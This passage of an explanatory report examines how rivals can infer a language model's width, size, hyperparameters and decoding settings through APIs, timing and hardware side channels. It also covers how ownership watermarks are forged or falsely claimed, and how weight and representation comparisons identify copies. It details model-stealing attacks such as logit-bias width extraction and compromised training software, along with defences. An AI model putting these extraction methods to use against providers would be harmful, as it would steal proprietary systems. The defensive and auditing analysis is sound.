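*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that different optimisers leave consistently different properties in a language model's weights, and that a model forgets less during fine-tuning if the developer uses the same optimiser as in the original training. A rival might therefore be able to test which optimiser Pellworth used by fine-tuning copies of the model with each candidate and comparing how much they forget. The rival would learn little, since developers choose from a short list of optimisers.

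Weights that training barely touched may preserve more precise evidence. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 1,461 exercises in building, repairing and analysing small networks directly from their weights, and it solved 83% of them. Their results include reading a random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights, back from weights that training had left unchanged. They also include dividing out 392 steps of weight decay from weights that had received no gradient. Such a weight shrinks by the same factor at every step if the learning rate η is constant:

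final weight = starting weight × (1 − ηλ)^(number of steps)

With a learning rate η of 0.001 and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, weight decay would shrink a weight by about 4% in 392 steps. Someone who knew the starting weight and the number of steps could use the shrinkage to calculate the product ηλ without any training data. However, inferring an unknown decay is harder than removing a known one. A large model's learning rate also normally changes during training, so the calculation would give only a total over the whole run.

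Published loss curves may also reveal hyperparameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that with a high weight decay, the loss falls slowly at first and rapidly near the end. Zhang's results suggest that a classifier could learn to recognise such a pattern, but the attacker would again need curves from many comparable models.

The most complete theft of a language model's training settings so far reads them directly instead of inferring them from the finished model. In *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), compromised software inside the developer's training system reads the settings and hides them in the model, and an accomplice can then retrieve them from the weights or through the API. The researchers recovered every setting correctly for 19 combinations of model and dataset, with models of up to seven billion parameters. They estimate that finding a competitive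 recipe for the largest of these takes up to 20 days of computing on a graphics chip, while the compromised software reads it in under a second. The attacker must first get that software into the developer's system, which is much harder than downloading or querying a model.

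## What do a language model's API and hardware reveal about its size and settings?

An API can reveal a language model's exact width for a few dollars if it returns enough information about the logits. Researchers showed this on several OpenAI models in 2024, and OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs. Outsiders can still estimate a model's width, depth and parameter count from single probabilities, response times and answers to factual questions, but the estimates are rough and some are expensive. Temperature and other decoding settings are easier to infer if the attacker knows the probabilities the model computed before the software applied those settings.

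### Why logits reveal the width

Regularisation strength can be inferred only indirectly from a finished model, but width limits which logits the model can produce. Suppose a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. It stores a vector for each token: (1, 0) for "shall", (0, 1) for "will", (1, 1) for "may" and (1, −1) for "must". Each token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the model's internal vector.

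If a prompt produces the internal vector (1, 0), the four logits are (1, 0, 1, 1). If another prompt produces (0, 1), they are (0, 1, 1, −1). Any other internal vector (a, b) gives a times the first response plus b times the second. So if a third response begins with 2 and 3, the rest of it has to follow:

2 × (1, 0, 1, 1) + 3 × (0, 1, 1, −1) = (2, 3, 5, −1)

Without seeing the token vectors, an outsider can notice that every new response is a combination of the first two and conclude that the model computes all four logits from two numbers. A response of (2, 3, 5, 0) would not be such a combination, so the width would have to be at least three.

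The same holds for real models. If W is the table of token vectors, with one row per token and h columns, and H holds the internal vectors for many prompts, then the table of responses is

Q = W × H

and Q can contain at most h independent responses. DeepSeek's V4-Pro has a width of 7,168, so after 7,168 independent responses, every further one must be a combination of those.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) turned this into an attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Computers round their calculations, so no real response is an exact combination of others. The researchers therefore measured how much the responses vary in each independent direction and looked for the point where the variation suddenly drops to the level of rounding errors. On five of six open-weight models, the position of the drop matched the true width to within one.

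The sixth model, GPT-2 Small, has a width of 768, but the attack measured it as 757. When the researchers examined the model's internal vectors directly, they found only 757 directions in use at normal precision. At higher precision, the other 11 were present but very weak. The attack therefore measures the width a model effectively uses, which can be smaller than the width its developer chose.

### What it cost to measure OpenAI's models

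No commercial API returned complete sets of logits, but OpenAI's API did return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, for the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias feature also let customers raise or lower the logits of chosen tokens. An attacker could raise an unlikely token until it appeared among the top five, read its value and subtract the increase. By repeating this for other tokens, the attacker could reconstruct the logits one small group at a time. To find the width, the attacker needed logits for only slightly more tokens than the width itself, rather than for the whole vocabulary.

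With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed that every width they found was correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
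| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers recovered the last layer, which is the table of token vectors, for ada and babbage with very small errors, but only up to a change of coordinates. For example, if a developer doubled every token vector and halved every internal vector, the logits would stay the same, so nobody can tell from the logits which version the developer uses.

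At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for under $1,000.

Finlayson and colleagues also used the logits as a natural fingerprint. The tiny model can only produce logits of the form (a, b, a + b, a − b), and a model with other token vectors would produce logits of a different form. One complete set of logits is enough to identify which of several known models produced it. If a rival's API revealed a complete set, Pellworth could recognise its own last layer in the rival's service.

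The attack stole only the last layer, which in V4-Pro would hold about 0.9 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters, or 0.06%. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. The attack mattered more because it was the first to extract precise information from a commercial language model through its API.

### Closing the API

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers have since removed logit bias and reveal only the log-probability of each token the model generates.

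A provider that wants to keep more of these features could allow log-probabilities or logit bias in a request, but not both. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but does not prevent it, because an attacker can still find out how much bias each token needs to become the model's most likely output. The provider could instead replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. That would stop the attack, but some customers use logit bias to steer a model's output in ways that a ban cannot.

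A limit on how often a customer can query the same prompt is hard to enforce, because an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. To detect this, the provider would have to keep and compare records of all customers' prompts, which is a privacy risk.

A provider could also disguise the width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's last layer and fed them random numbers too small to noticeably affect the model's predictions. The model then appeared to have a width of 1,024.

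Adding ordinary noise to the logits may be less effective. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, tested this on an artificial model with a width of 64. The error in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise, but the attack still recovered the correct width even when the noise was as large as the logits. Real models have less tidy logits, so less noise might be enough to hide their width, but it would probably also damage the answers.

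### Below the last layer

The attack recovers only the last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to lower layers, because those layers are nonlinear and their outputs don't combine as simply as logits do. Khilar argues that the obstacle is more basic, since different lower layers can produce exactly the same outputs, so no number of queries can distinguish between them.

In his artificial model, the internal vector has 64 entries, but the inputs vary in only eight independent directions. The layer below the last one has 32 neurons, each with 64 input weights. Changes to those weights make no difference if they affect only the 56 directions that the inputs never use, so 32 × 56 = 1,792 of the 2,048 weights, or 87.5%, are impossible to determine.

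The number of neurons is also uncertain. Khilar added two neurons that cancelled each other out, which raised the number from 32 to 34 without changing any output. Attackers have used similar dummy neurons to hide watermarks in image classifiers.

These results show that the obstacle exists, but not how large it is in a commercial model. Khilar chose the eight input directions, and a model that uses more of its directions would leave fewer weights undetermined. He leaves open whether a general impossibility result holds for realistic architectures. Developers also have no reason to train pairs of neurons that cancel out, so an attacker might guess the real design even when several designs fit the outputs.

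The argument also offers little protection against copying, because a thief who wants a model that gives Pellworth's answers can use any of several equivalent sets of weights. Which set Pellworth used matters more to a rival who wants to know what Pellworth built.

### NightVision: one probability at a time

Ellis and colleagues tested whether an attacker can still find a model's dimensions through a restricted API. Their method, NightVision, uses only the log-probability of each generated token and the API's response time.

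Without logit bias, an attacker sees a token's log-probability only when the model generates that token. NightVision therefore uses unusual prompts that almost any token could follow, and sends each one many times. It keeps only the tokens that appeared after every prompt in a large group. This gives a complete table of log-probabilities for those prompts and tokens, and the attacker can count the independent responses in it much as Carlini and colleagues did.

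The table must contain more shared tokens than the model's width, which is why the attack needs so many queries. It also contains fewer tokens than a full set of logits, so the strengths decline gradually instead of dropping suddenly. NightVision estimates the width from a bend in the curve and rounds it to a multiple of 128, because developers usually choose such widths.

Across 32 open-weight models, the estimated width was wrong by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. The average error was 9% for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. The error reached 49% to 64% for the ordinary models that were hardest to estimate.

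To estimate the number of layers, NightVision measures how long the model takes to start replying to long prompts. At each layer, a typical language model compares every token in the prompt with the tokens before it, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. For long prompts,

response time ≈ β × layers × width × (prompt length)² + α

The attacker finds α and β by timing models whose dimensions are public. If the target has the same width as one of these models but its response time grows twice as fast, it probably has twice as many layers.

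An error in the estimated width causes errors in the other estimates. Suppose a model has 64 layers and a width of 4,096, but the attacker believes the width is 5,000. The attacker would then infer from the response times that the model has about 52 layers. The parameter count grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so the attacker's estimate of the parameter count would be about 22% too high.

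With an accurate width, NightVision's estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. For smaller models, the errors often exceeded 100%. With the researchers' own width estimates, the average error for models with four to 30 billion parameters was about 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count.

### What NightVision would cost

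NightVision needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, and the median in the tests was about 400 billion. That would cost $200,000 to $400,000 at $1 per million tokens, or $20,000 to $40,000 at ten cents per million. Nearly all the money goes to estimating the width, since the timing measurements take only 10 million tokens, or $10 at the higher price. To get within 30% of the true width, the attack used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini's method would have needed.

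Such an attack would also be hard to hide. The researchers' largest tests used roughly 40 tokens per request. At that rate, 200 billion tokens would take about five billion requests, around 300 times the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported.

The largest commercial models would probably be harder targets. None of the tested models had a width above 4,096 or more than 30 billion parameters. Even with the maximum number of queries, about 800 billion tokens, the method collected too few shared tokens and so underestimated the width of Llama-3.1-8B, which is a little over half as wide as V4-Pro.

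The researchers also ran the models on their own machines and timed one request at a time, whereas a commercial service may combine requests from many customers and divide a model among many chips. The attacker may not know which chips the service uses. The method worked about as well when the researchers calibrated it on one type of Nvidia chip and applied it to another, but they had other models running on the second chip for comparison. The same timing formula did not fit Qwen 3.5, a model family with a different attention design.

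The restrictions of 2024 turned an exact measurement of a model's width, which cost between $1 and $800, into a rough estimate that could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A provider that returns only text prevents the width attack altogether, but its customers can still measure response times.

### Leaks from the hardware

An attacker with access to the machine can learn more than an API customer. A processor does more work for a wide layer than for a narrow one, and this affects its power consumption, memory traffic and running time. A recording of the power consumption may show a pattern that repeats once for each layer.

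The cache, a small, fast memory on the processor, can reveal a model's dimensions to another program on the same machine. When the model loads its data into the cache, it pushes out some of the other program's data, and that program can measure the delay when it reads that data again. The timing of these delays depends on how the model divides up its calculations, which in turn depends on the size of its layers.

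Researchers demonstrated such attacks on neural networks before large language models became common. In 2018, Duddu and colleagues used a network's total running time to narrow down its possible designs. In 2020, Wei and colleagues showed that an attacker on the same server could recover the size of every hidden layer by observing how a graphics chip switches between programs, according to Carlini and colleagues.

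These attacks threaten Pellworth if it rents part of a shared server or sells a device that runs its model. They are less of a concern if it has machines to itself, because customers who connect over the internet see only the total response time. Pellworth could disguise that too by delaying some replies, but customers would wait longer.

### Estimating size from what a model knows

Two methods published in 2026 estimate a model's size using only the text of its answers. Both rely on the assumption that larger models memorise more, and test how much the model has memorised.

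In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks language models about obscure facts, such as the year a little-known museum opened or the field a computer scientist works in. A model cannot work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them. Earlier research suggests that language models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

Li wrote 1,400 questions of varying difficulty, and used the 1,311 that remained after removing ambiguous ones. On 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose by about 15.9 percentage points each time the number of parameters grew tenfold:

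accuracy ≈ 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters) + constant

Li uses this line to estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered 82.6% of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 68.2%. The 14.4-point difference suggests that GPT-5.5 is about eight times as large. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters and Claude Sonnet 5 has 584 billion.

Li's 90% band runs from about a third of the estimate to about 3.2 times the estimate, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. In a test that hid each open-weight model's size in turn, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. Above one trillion parameters, the line is fitted to very few models of known size.

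Refusals can distort the result even more. A refusal earns no credit even when the model could have answered correctly, and losing eight percentage points of accuracy cuts the estimated size to about a third. On one set of hard questions, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the time and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The estimate was 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but only 236 billion for Opus 4.8, a drop Li attributes to more refusals rather than a smaller model. Estimates for models that refuse often are therefore better read as minimums.

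An earlier version of the study took off points for wrong answers. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that this penalty strongly affected the estimates for leading models, and Li removed it.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) uses famous texts instead, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution. The model receives four to 24 words from one of 37 texts and has to supply the next word. Nikolić assumes that all large models were trained on these texts about equally often, so differences in how well they recall them mostly reflect size.

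This produces two lower bounds on the target's size. The first comes from a curve fitted to 19 open-weight models that use every parameter for every prediction. When Nikolić hid each model's size in turn, the curve's estimate was always within a factor of two of the true size, so he takes half the estimate as a safe minimum. The second is the size of the largest of these 19 models that the target clearly beats. The final answer is the higher of the two bounds. A full test takes a few million tokens, which would cost a few dollars at $1 per million.

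Nikolić's evidence for equal exposure is that the same texts are easy or hard for different models, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But some texts are more predictable than others, so the rankings would be similar even if some models had been trained on all the texts far more often. The method also assumes that the developer has not trained the model to avoid reciting books, as a company worried about copyright might.

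### Do these methods work on mixture-of-experts models?

A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, the total number of parameters and the number it uses per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses about three billion per token. A memory test could reflect either number or something in between.

Li found that the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in factual accuracy among 41 mixture-of-experts models, compared with 41% for the number of parameters in use. This makes sense if facts are spread across all the sub-networks. But individual estimates can be far off. Li's method put Llama 4 Scout at about 18 billion parameters, when it has 109 billion.

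Li suspects that the estimate of Scout's size is too low because the model refuses too often. But Nikolić's curve also put Scout far too low, at 37 billion parameters, and it is based on completing famous sentences rather than answering obscure questions. Refusals may therefore not fully explain the low estimates.

Nikolić seeks a lower bound on the size of a mixture-of-experts model, not its exact size. He argues that the bound should still hold because such a model can't remember more than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters. He tested this on 16 open-weight models, and the bounds were between 11% and 86% of the sizes he lists. Six of the models have names that state both the total number of parameters and the number in use, and the curve's estimate always fell between the two. For example, the estimate for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters with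 17 billion in use, was 156 billion.

One result casts doubt on the argument. The curve put WizardLM-2 8x22B at 302 billion parameters, and halving that estimate gave a minimum of 151 billion. This is below the 176 billion that Nikolić lists, but the true size is probably smaller than either figure. Nikolić's number is 8 × 22, which ignores that the eight sub-networks share some of their weights. Mistral gives 141 billion for Mixtral 8x22B, the model from which Microsoft made WizardLM-2, and by that count the minimum was too high. These minimums are therefore safer to treat as likely than as guaranteed.

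The table compares the two methods on closed models. Li's figures are for the better-scoring version of each model, with their 90% bands in brackets.

| Model | Li's estimate | Nikolić's lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2 trillion (0.7–6.9) | 111 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.6 trillion (0.5–5.1) | 433 billion |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion (0.3–3.4) | 111 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.8 trillion (0.2–2.5) | 405 billion |

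The estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because a model with two trillion parameters also has more than 111 billion. But the methods rank the models differently by size. Li puts GPT-4.1 above Claude Opus 4.6, while Nikolić's curve puts GPT-4.1 at 122 billion parameters and Opus at 866 billion. If Li's estimate for GPT-4.1 is right, the curve is too low by a factor of 18, compared with a factor of five for its worst underestimate among the 16 open-weight models. The two methods come close to agreeing only if GPT-4.1 is near the bottom of Li's band.

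At least one of the methods must therefore be measuring something besides size, such as training data or how often the model refuses to answer. A rival could use these methods to tell a very large model from a small one, but not to copy a model's dimensions.

### Inferring temperature and other decoding settings

Decoding settings act on the model's probabilities, so an attacker who knows those probabilities can work out the settings by comparing the probabilities with the model's output. Naseh and colleagues use "inner distribution" for the probabilities before decoding and "final distribution" for those after it. Their attack estimates the final distribution by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each reply appears.

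In the earlier example, the inner probabilities of "shall" and "will" were 73% and 27%. Suppose a rival asks Pellworth's model for this word 1,000 times and gets "shall" 880 times and "will" 120 times. Temperature divides every logit by t, so

t = log(inner ratio) / log(observed ratio) = log(73/27) / log(880/120) ≈ 0.5

The rival needs the inner probabilities of only two tokens. With 1,000 replies, random variation would usually change the result by less than 0.05.

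Top-k and nucleus sampling both remove unlikely tokens completely, but they leave different traces. Top-k sampling allows the same number of different tokens to appear after every prompt. With nucleus sampling, the number varies, but the probabilities those tokens had before the others were removed always add up to about the same total. If Pellworth's model always picks the most likely token, it gives the same reply each time it receives the same prompt.

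Naseh and colleagues identified the decoding method almost perfectly on versions of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, and estimated the settings accurately, even when a system combined several methods.

The attack depends on finding the inner probabilities. This is easiest when a company has built its product on somebody else's model, as many start-ups do. If Pellworth's drafting service runs on an open-weight model, the rival can download the same model and calculate the probabilities itself. If Pellworth trained its own model and its API returns only text, the rival has nothing to compare the replies with, and may be unable to tell a lower temperature from a more confident model.

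Naseh and colleagues also tested a defence that slightly changes the final distribution. It shifted the attacker's estimates of temperature and of the nucleus total by about 0.1 on average, with little effect on how natural the text was, as scored by a language model. An error of 0.1 is noticeable on settings that usually lie between 0 and 1, but the estimates would still give a rival a good starting point for its own tests.

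### The case for disclosing size

Outsiders also have legitimate reasons to want to know a model's size. Nikolić points out that nobody can tell whether a closed model beats an open one because of better methods and data or just because it is larger without knowing its size. Size largely determines how much computing power and memory a model needs, so a buyer who knows it can judge whether a price is reasonable. He suggests that providers may have a commercial motive for hiding the size.

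Auditors can use the same techniques to check that customers get the model they pay for. Gao and colleagues, whose work Li cites, tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers distributed differently from those of Meta's own weights. Some may only have stored the weights less precisely to save money, which customers would also want to know. Finlayson and colleagues showed that complete logits can reveal some kinds of updates to a model. API restrictions that protect a provider's secrets therefore also make these checks harder.

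OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding GPT-4's size and architecture. Both reasons have some merit, since knowing which dimensions worked can save a rival some experiments, and attackers can more easily attack a system they understand. But DeepSeek publishes its models' dimensions and still competes, and a parameter count reveals nothing about the training data or learning rate.

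A provider could publish the parameter count and keep the rest of the design secret. For a mixture-of-experts model, buyers would need both the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory the model takes up, and the number used for each token, which largely determines how much computing each token requires.

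## What else can protect a model or prove who made it?

An owner can register a model before releasing it, compare a suspect's weights with its own, or keep thieves from getting the weights. Registration matters because a watermark alone doesn't prove who owns a model. A thief can add a second watermark, or make a key that fits a model someone else trained. In a 2026 test, comparing weights identified more than nine in ten related pairs of language models with no false matches, but the comparison requires both sets of weights. None of these measures limits what someone can learn about a model from its answers.

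### Second watermarks and forged keys

If the rival with Pellworth's leaked weights leaves the watermark in place and claims the model as its own, it will need a watermark to show a court.

A thief could train its own watermark into a stolen model. In *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) added a second trigger set to classifiers that already carried Adi and colleagues' watermark, using 5,000 of the original training images and at most ten passes through the data. The classifiers then gave 93% to 98% of the new planted answers and lost between 0.3 and 3 percentage points of accuracy. On two of the four tasks, they gave only about half of the original planted answers. Adi and colleagues had argued that the owner's watermark would outlast a later one under fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found the opposite on three of the tasks, where 57% of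 the original answers and 82% of the new ones survived.

The rival could also forge a key without changing the model. In Uchida's scheme, the owner reads each bit by multiplying the averaged weights by a row of secret numbers and checking the sign of the total. The rival can choose any numbers for its own key, so it draws a row at random and, if the total has the wrong sign, reverses the sign of every number in the row, which also reverses the sign of the total. After repeating this for 256 rows, the rival has a key that reads its own company's name from a model it didn't train.

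In *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019), Fan, Ng and Chan used a more elaborate search to forge such a key in 50 seconds, about 2.5% of the time it took to train the network. They forged a trigger set in 100 seconds by adding faint noise to ordinary pictures until the network gave the labels they wanted. Neither forgery required training data, and both passed the usual checks. When they retrained the network for a different task, 28% of the forged triggers still worked, compared with 25% of the genuine ones.

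A dated commitment can counter both attacks. Before releasing its model, Pellworth publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model, key and message, like the one in Adi's scheme, and a trusted registry or public bulletin board records the date. A rival who needs the finished model to forge a key or add a mark will have a later commitment date, so the judge can favor the earlier commitment.

Registering a model with a timestamp costs very little, but it protects only owners who have done it, and a thief who registers the model first would win an ownership dispute. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) knew of no existing model with such a timestamp when they wrote *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*.

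Li and colleagues tried to make a second watermark impossible to add. Their method, null embedding, ties a network's ordinary accuracy to the owner's bit string from the start of training. Adding another string later ruined the network, and repairing it took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch. But Liu and colleagues argue, without having tested it, that their own attack would also work against this scheme because it doesn't alter the model.

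### Passport layers

Fan and colleagues proposed countering forged keys in a different way, by making a network's accuracy depend on the key, which they called a passport. Forgery is otherwise easy because the network works equally well whichever key somebody presents.

Many image networks multiply the output of each filter by a scale factor and then add a constant. Normally these numbers are stored with the other weights. A passport layer calculates them from a secret instead:

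scale factor = average of (W ∗ s)

Here W is the filter's weights, s is the passport, and ∗ means applying the filter to the passport as if it were an image. The signs of the scale factors encode the owner's signature. With a wrong passport, the scale factors are wrong and the network classifies badly, so a forger has to find a different passport that still gives good accuracy. Fan and colleagues thought this infeasible because scale factors rarely change sign during fine-tuning.

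Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) found a way round this in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*. They replaced each passport layer with an ordinary one and passed its scale factors through a small extra network, which made it easier for training to flip their signs. With less than 10% of the training data, the stolen network came within 2% of its original accuracy. In a preliminary experiment that used all the data, only about 60% of the new signs matched the owner's, compared with 50% by chance.

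Liu and colleagues point out that this attack does not account for dated commitments. If Pellworth had registered its passport, a thief would not win the dispute with a substitute made later. But a passport also keeps the network from working for a thief who doesn't have it, and registration can't restore that protection once the thief has trained a replacement passport.

Tang, Du and Hu (2020), in *Deep Serial Number*, built a similar lock that requires a small pattern stamped on every input. Their network classified 99.8% of handwritten digits correctly with the pattern and 9.2% without it. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training images raised accuracy without the pattern to 94.7%. They found that this took about as much computing as training a new network from scratch, so a thief would gain little from the stolen weights. However, digits are so easy to learn that this result is weak evidence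 about models that are expensive to train.

### Accusing a model that nobody copied

A dated commitment doesn't stop an accuser who prepares false evidence in advance. Liu and colleagues showed how to do this with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. These pictures often fool other classifiers for the same task, including ones trained later.

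The dishonest accuser trains its own model and a few unrelated ones, then searches for pictures that all of them misclassify in the same way. It registers these pictures as its trigger set. When somebody else later trains a similar model independently, that model makes many of the same mistakes, and they look like planted answers. The search took between 9 and 19 minutes on one graphics chip, not counting the time to train the extra models.

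The table shows how many of 100 triggers matched under Adi's scheme. The models that Liu and colleagues falsely accused differed from the accuser's in both architecture and training data.

| Task | Most matches by an unrelated model, honest triggers | Fewest matches by a real copy | Falsely accused model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 48 | 94 |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 15 | 32 | 73 |
| Face attributes (Amazon Rekognition) | 26 | 59 | 68 |

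Amazon's commercial service looked more like a stolen copy than some real copies did. The false claims succeeded against all six schemes tested when the threshold was halfway between unrelated models and copies. But when the threshold was set at the level of the least faithful copy, they failed against one scheme on two of the three tasks and against DAWN in one test. The accuser needs data similar to the victim's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be safer.

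Fingerprints that owners find in a model, rather than plant there, are also vulnerable to false ownership claims. *FIT-Print* (2025) reports successful false claims against three such methods and proposes fingerprints aimed at a specific target answer as a remedy.

The best defence against a false claim is for the judge to test the accuser's triggers on several independently trained models. If those models all appear stolen too, the judge can reject the claim. The accuser could try to learn which models the judge uses and craft triggers that don't make them appear stolen, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of disputes or charging for them. The judge could also choose the triggers, but for a planted watermark this would have to be done before every model's release, even though few owners ever go to court.

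Someone accused of stealing a model can do less to defend themselves. When Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist adversarial examples, the false matches fell from 94 to about 33, still above the halfway threshold of 29 for Adi's scheme. The training also lowered the model's accuracy by three percentage points. This kind of training takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

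### Comparing the weights

An owner who can get hold of the suspect's weights may not need a planted mark at all. *HuRef* starts from the observation that once a language model has finished most of its initial training, further training barely changes the direction of its weights. If one model's weights form a list a and the other's a list b, their cosine similarity is

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

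The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For two lists of a million random numbers, it would normally be within 0.002 of zero. Language models have billions of weights, so chance resemblance is not much of a problem.

Rearrangement is. A thief can reorder the neurons throughout a model without changing its answers, and on Llama-3.1-8B this lowered the similarity from 1 to 0.04. HuRef therefore also compares products of weight tables that the thief has to reorder in the same way. If P is the reordering and A and B are two such tables, then

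(AP)(BP)ᵀ = ABᵀ

and the reordering cancels out. In the same test, this second comparison still gave 1.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tested both comparisons on seven families of open-weight models, including fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. At a threshold of 0.5, the direct comparison recognised 91.7% of related pairs and the comparison of products 93.9%. Neither flagged any unrelated pair. The second test covered 672 unrelated pairs from only 21 combinations of families, so the evidence on false matches is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

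The best-known way to defeat the comparison of products is to train the model further or prune it. The comparison's score for Llama-2-7b fell to 0.46 in a Chinese version trained on 13 billion more tokens, and to 0.02 in Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion more. Versions pruned to a fraction of their size scored between 0.29 and 0.57. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) cite 25,000 hours of chip time for Code Llama's additional training in *REEF*. At that rate, training on 13 billion tokens would take about 650 hours, which a commercial thief could easily afford.

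The direct comparison still identified both retrained models in the 2026 test, with scores of 0.93 and 0.53. (Zhang and colleagues had measured almost zero for the same models, perhaps because the two teams matched the weights differently.) A thief who rearranges and retrains a model could therefore evade both comparisons.

### Comparing what happens inside the models

REEF compares the models' internal vectors instead of their weights. The examiner gives both models the same 200 questions and records the vector each computes at one layer. Two models may use different coordinates, or vectors of different lengths, so the examiner doesn't compare the vectors directly. For each model, REEF makes a table of how similar every question's vector is to every other's. If K and L are the two tables, the score is

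CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

where H measures how far two tables agree after centring. Reordering the neurons has no effect on the tables, so it can't change the score. Zhang and colleagues reported an average score of 0.997 for models descended from Llama-2-7b and 0.22 for unrelated ones. They also tried to evade the test by fine-tuning a model to change its internal vectors, and the model became useless.

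False accusations were the bigger problem. In the 2026 test, REEF recognised every related pair of models but also flagged every unrelated pair. Tang and colleagues give two reasons. First, the formula overstates similarity when the vectors are long and there are few questions. Two sets of 200 random vectors with 8,192 entries each scored 0.976, which a corrected formula reduced to 0.001. Second, models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways, so unrelated models still averaged 0.65 with the corrected formula. Qwen3-1.7b was slightly closer to an unrelated model (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

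REEF is better at ranking candidate parents than at judging whether two given models are related. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to look for the parents of 22 models. The true parent ranked first in 15 cases and in the top three in 21. Such a ranking would help an investigator decide which models to examine more closely, but it isn't enough evidence to accuse anyone.

Tang and colleagues propose measuring how strongly each layer changes the internal vector. At the same threshold, their method classified every related and unrelated pair correctly. An attacker who knew the method could lower the score on their own test questions, but it stayed above the threshold on the owner's secret questions. So far, the only available results come from Tang and colleagues, who leave other architectures and stronger attacks for later work.

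All these comparisons are symmetrical, so if Pellworth's model resembles a rival's, either could be the copy. Pellworth needs a dated commitment to its weights, or records of how it trained them, to show which came first.

### Traces of the training data, and records of training

Dataset inference tests a suspect model for traces of the owner's training data instead of the owner's weights. Pictures a classifier trained on tend to lie further from its decision boundary, the point at which its answer would change, than pictures it has never seen. A model copied from the owner's, even by training on its answers, should inherit some of this difference. The owner measures these distances in the suspect model for private training pictures and for public ones, then tests whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. This can work through an API.

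However, an independent model trained on similar data can show the same gap. On Liu and colleagues' scale of 0 to 100, an independent CIFAR-10 model scored as high as 90, while a real copy scored as low as 73, so no threshold could separate copies from independent models. A rival that trained on the same kind of public contracts as Pellworth might look guilty of copying for this reason alone.

A dishonest accuser can also alter its training images in advance so that any similar model places them far from the boundary. An honest test of Amazon's service gave 0, while the manipulated test gave 99.9.

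In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the owner saves intermediate versions of the weights during training, along with the data used between them. A judge with these records and the final weights can repeat the training steps and check that each version leads to the next. This method has no detection rate to compare with the others, because the judge tests whether a training history is genuine, not whether two models are related.

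Liu and colleagues list three weaknesses of training records. The records prove nothing about a copy the thief has changed even slightly. A thief willing to spend as much as the owner did could produce a valid training history. Later researchers also found a way to forge a history for less than the original training cost. The records are still useful alongside a comparison of weights, which can connect an altered copy to the owner's model but can't show which is older. However, the owner has to be willing to show a judge its training data, which may also be a trade secret.

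### Keeping the weights from leaving

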